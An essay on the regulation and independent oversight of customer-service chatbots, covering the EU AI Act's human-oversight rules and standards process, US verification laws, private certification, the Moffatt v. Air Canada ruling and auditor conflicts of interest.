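Model makers already write policies. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, describes how its models should behave and sets boundaries that a deployer's instructions cannot override. Such boundaries suit rules that should be the same for every customer, such as a rule against helping people build weapons. But OpenAI cannot know how many days a particular home insurance contract allows, so the insurer has to write that rule.

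One body can safely hold some of these powers together. The insurer can both write the rules about its own contracts and compensate customers when the chatbot breaks those rules. Certification is harder to combine with the others, because anyone who built the supervisor, sells it or would pay for its failures has a reason to report that it works.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The developer either builds oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article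 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act does not require a second automated system that checks every answer. A supervisor that holds doubtful answers for a person to review could help a company comply with Article 14, but so could other arrangements.

Many chatbots also fall outside the article. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, including decisions about creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. A chatbot that answers questions about home insurance claims is probably not on the list, although the insurer must still tell customers they are talking to a machine.

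Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the date for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, the date Chaturvedi and colleagues give. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, names late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

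Once the rules apply, a company that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

### How a standard gains legal force

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must be able to intervene or how to test for automation bias. A harmonised standard is meant to supply such details, and it gains legal force in five steps:

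1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has done so, including human oversight, record keeping and accuracy.
2. A committee called JTC 21 writes a draft. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, and its experts join through national standards bodies.
3. The draft goes out for public comment, known as the enquiry, and then normally to a formal vote.
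4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the requirements of the Act.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fifth step, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Without the presumption, the company has to show that its own methods satisfy the law.

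The content of a standard therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a standard on human oversight required trained reviewers and an override button but no measurement of how many errors the reviewers miss. A company whose reviewers released a third of the wrong answers they saw could still benefit from the presumption.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to develop and monitor its AI systems. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month.

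Companies can already obtain certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The European Commission found the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the standard has a different understanding of risk and a different overall aim.

The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, which run most chatbots. Their makers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, each maker divides four responsibilities among its staff and management: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The insurer could copy this division. However, the code covers "systemic" risks, such as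 large-scale cyberattacks, and not mistakes like a wrong filing deadline.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The standard closest to a supervisor's work is prEN 18229-3:2026, on human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Because it is still a draft, following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. It applies to every sector and is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

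Its table of contents divides human oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. An insurance employee who reviews answers a supervisor has held would be intervening after an alert. If the supervisor only recorded suspicious answers for someone to read the next day, that would be retrospective review.

The draft also has sections on reaction times, overloaded reviewers, situations in which no person could intervene fast enough, and testing for automation bias. The section on testing could partly answer Ben Green's objection that oversight policies expect people to do things they cannot reliably do, if the final standard makes companies measure their reviewers' mistakes.

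Only the part on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a heading about stopping the system from issuing unreviewed outputs. That part also covers reviewers' independence. The draft therefore seems to require companies to hold every output for review only in this use, and to let them choose among measures elsewhere. Allowing that choice would make sense for chatbots, since the insurer's staff could not approve 200,000 answers a year, but it also means the standard is unlikely to require the kind of supervisor Yeomans proposes.

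### Faster drafting and the complaint to the Ombudsman

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to finish the standards by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main measures. A small group of experts already working on the standards would complete six of the most delayed drafts, then return them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry was positive, the organisations would also skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

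The organisations called these measures exceptional and temporary, and the enquiry stayed open to everyone. But a consumer group that found a serious gap during an enquiry might have to wait for the second edition of the standard to see it fixed, while companies could already rely on the first. The Commission's review would then be the main chance to stop a faulty standard before it gained legal force.

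By then, the process was already under investigation. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, had complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The complaint concerned how the committee normally worked, because the faster procedure did not yet exist. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of rules that would have legal effect. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

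The Commission replied in February 2026 that private organisations write the standards and hold the documents. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and a code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about one another's affiliations. The Commission also argued that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the EU court ruling giving the public access to harmonised standards therefore does not cover drafts and minutes.

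The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Outsiders cannot check this figure without the members' affiliations. It also doesn't show who writes the text, and employees of a large company can usually spend more time on drafting than volunteers can. The Commission considers industry's central role reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

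Consumer representatives and public authorities provide some counterweight. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work in all fields. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems such as technical requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to cite the standard. Governments and the European Parliament can object after the Commission cites it.

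*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and accepted that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she urged it to press the standards organisations to be more open and suggested how. The public still doesn't know who employs the experts.

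### Independent verification in the United States

American proposals rely more on outside verifiers than on detailed standards. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 sets rules for independent organisations that check whether AI models and systems comply with California law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, who must meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity.

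Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined set of expectations to audit against. The insurer can use a register to see which auditors meet the state's conditions, but not to decide how many wrong deadlines are too many.

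Two other states acted earlier in the year. Virginia ordered a formal study of independent verification in April, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In Connecticut's pilot, the state sets the safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products achieve them, and participating companies can advertise the result. Fathom developed and promotes this model, so its account is not neutral.

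At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, license verifiers to monitor the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. Fathom compares the draft with proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published at around the same time:

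| Proposal | What CAISI would set | Independence of the verifier | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | The required safety outcomes | Government licence | Attorneys general can go to court |
| Anthropic | The required safety outcomes | Licence, pooled funding and safeguards against choosing a lenient evaluator | The government could block or deter release |
| OpenAI | The method of auditing | The developer hires its own auditor | The government would have an advisory role |

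All of these laws and proposals concern audits of a model, system or product. As CIO Dive and Fathom describe them, none would require anyone to check a chatbot's individual answers before customers see them. The federal draft also covers only catastrophic risks, so it excludes the insurer's problem.

An audit could still cover a supervisor. Fathom cites OpenAI's advice that evaluators should test the whole system around a model, including its tools and memory, because these affect what it can do. A verifier in Connecticut that tested the insurer's chatbot this way would count the wrong answers that reached customers after the supervisor had checked them. However, the results would apply only to the version tested. As Chaturvedi and colleagues note, makers update models and deployers change documents after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.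 A certificate should therefore name the versions of the chatbot, supervisor and policy documents, and require a new test when any of them changes substantially.

Fathom would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It expects companies to volunteer because a certificate could help them attract customers, get insurance and gain legal clarity. Careful companies would probably volunteer first. If "legal clarity" came to mean protection from lawsuits, a customer who lost a claim because of a certified chatbot could be left without compensation.

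### Private certification

Companies can also buy certification that no law requires. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a business. Companies that pass an audit can get insurance against the agents' mistakes. The standard requires regular testing by outside experts and technical safeguards against hallucinated answers, such as a filter that checks whether a source supports the output.

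AIUC-1 comes closer to supervising individual answers than the public measures do, because a groundedness filter works on each answer. But the certificate applies to the whole system. It confirms that a filter exists and has passed certain tests, which doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch the insurer's wrong deadline.

Linking the certificate to insurance gives the certifier a reason to be careful, because an underwriter that approves a poor supervisor may have to pay for the supervisor's errors. But an underwriter that wants to grow may still accept weak clients, and it has little reason to prevent losses that its contracts exclude or that customers never notice. It would also rely on the standard to attract business, so somebody else should publish how often certified systems fail.

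### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A Canadian case shows how existing law can hold a deployer responsible for its chatbot's words. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

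Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

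The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy. The tribunal did not think this excused the airline, because a customer had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. An insurer probably could not escape responsibility for telling a customer "You have 30 days" merely by linking to a contract that allows 14.

The decision does not bind other courts and did not require Air Canada to install any particular safeguard. The exchange took place before most companies used language models for customer service, but the reasoning depends on who published the information and who relied on it, so the chatbot's technology should make little difference. A company with a well-tested supervisor could argue that it had taken reasonable care. That argument would give companies a reason to install one, though it could also leave some customers to bear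 the cost of the remaining errors.

Compensation alone may not give the insurer a financial reason to prevent wrong deadlines. The insurer pays $5,000 whether a customer gets the right deadline and files in time, or gets the wrong one, loses the claim and wins the same amount in damages. If only one in ten customers who lose a claim this way sues successfully, the insurer pays an average of $500 per lost claim and saves $4,500. Legal costs and lost reputation reduce this saving, but a regulator may still need to impose penalties or require the insurer to find and pay the other nine customers.

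### When the checked company pays the checker

Credit rating agencies are a well-known example of a checker with the wrong incentives. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors paid for most ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, the rating agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities based on risky home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies' conflict of interest contributed to these failures, as did models that underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But an agency that questioned those models would have risked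 losing customers to its competitors.

A supervisor's auditor would face similar pressure if the insurer chose and paid it. Even honest auditors could produce misleading certificates if the insurer could hire several and publish only the passes. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad supervisor, and their errors are independent. If the insurer hires five, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

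The simplest remedy for shopping for a favorable audit is to register each audit before it begins and publish every result. To keep the auditor from depending on its client for fees, a public body could also assign the auditor and pay it from a pool to which all companies contribute, as Anthropic's mention of pooled funding suggests. In 2010, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies to certain securities, but the commission never introduced one. The EU has instead required issuers of some complex securities to change agencies periodically.

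Good evidence that such changes can work comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

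The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an answer is misleading. But the insurer's regulator could copy the design for filing deadlines, where there is usually a clear correct answer. An assigned auditor would draw its own random sample of 3,000 released answers, and a second auditor would recheck 150 of them without seeing the first auditor's verdicts.

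### The case for laboratories doing the work

The companies that build language models can read a model's internal activity, examine its training data and compare the model with versions they never released. An outside supervisor would struggle to match this. If a company discovers why its model invents deadlines, it can change the training and reduce the error for every deployer at once, while an outside supervisor can only catch the error each time it occurs.

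Laboratories also have an advantage over outside auditors in skill and speed. Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of them work for the laboratories. A laboratory can test a new version during development and delay it if the results are bad, while an outside auditor may need weeks to arrange access. By the time the audit ends, customers may be using a newer model. Giving many outsiders deep access would also increase the risk that somebody steals the model or the company's methods.

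An outside check can also give false comfort. If auditors see only what a company chooses to show them, as in the Boeing 737 MAX case, their approval may persuade customers to trust a system they would otherwise have questioned. A laboratory that has a reputation to protect and would have to pay for serious harm may check its own system more thoroughly than a poorly informed auditor would.

The case against the laboratories is mainly about incentives. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money when a check delays the model's release or makes it refuse more questions. The staff who run the check report to managers who are responsible for sales. Customers can't easily see whether the company tightened or relaxed a threshold, and a competitor that skips the work may release first. Fathom quotes Anthropic's own policy framework as stating that "self-assessment is not enough", even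 though the rule would also restrict Anthropic.

The laboratories also have much less of an advantage on questions about a deployer's own records, because an auditor with the customer's contract can check a filing deadline without access to the model.

It therefore makes sense to divide the work by type of error. Laboratories should test for faults that affect every deployer and correct them in training. Deployers should check answers against their own documents, and outside auditors should sample the results of both. To audit the laboratories, they need a legal right to information and secure on-site access, since otherwise they would depend on the laboratories' cooperation.

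### What a deployer cannot order a model maker to do

The insurer answers to its customers for a model it doesn't control. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe four layers of accountability: the model and its origins, the application built on it, human review, and governance. A deployer has authority over the last three but not over the model. If the maker refuses to correct a fault, the deployer can only choose another model, rely on its contract, or hope that regulation obliges the maker to act. According to the review, accountability most often breaks down in practice at the boundary between the model and the other layers.

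Suppose the maker updates the model and the new version starts giving 30 days for every filing deadline. The maker may not have told the insurer, which, as a deployer, usually cannot force it to do so. The customer has a contract with the insurer and will claim against it. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the maker, but standard terms for such services often limit the maker's liability, and a home insurer has little power to negotiate them.

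Four contract terms would help: notice before the model changes, a period when the old version stays available, prompt reports of known faults, and permission to share test results with an auditor. Large customers may be able to get these terms themselves, but smaller ones would need an industry group to negotiate for them or a law that makes the terms compulsory. The EU already requires makers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the companies that build on them, but that documentation may not match the version in use later.

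A supervisor gives the deployer some of the control it lacks over the model. The insurer can't order the maker to stop the model from generating "30 days", but it can stop its own chatbot from displaying the phrase when the contract allows 14 days. This works only if the insurer controls the supervisor's rules, records and updates. If it rents the supervisor from another company that can change the thresholds without notice, it has a second supplier whose changes it can't control. If it rents both from the same maker, one unannounced update could change both the chatbot's errors and the check meant to catch them.
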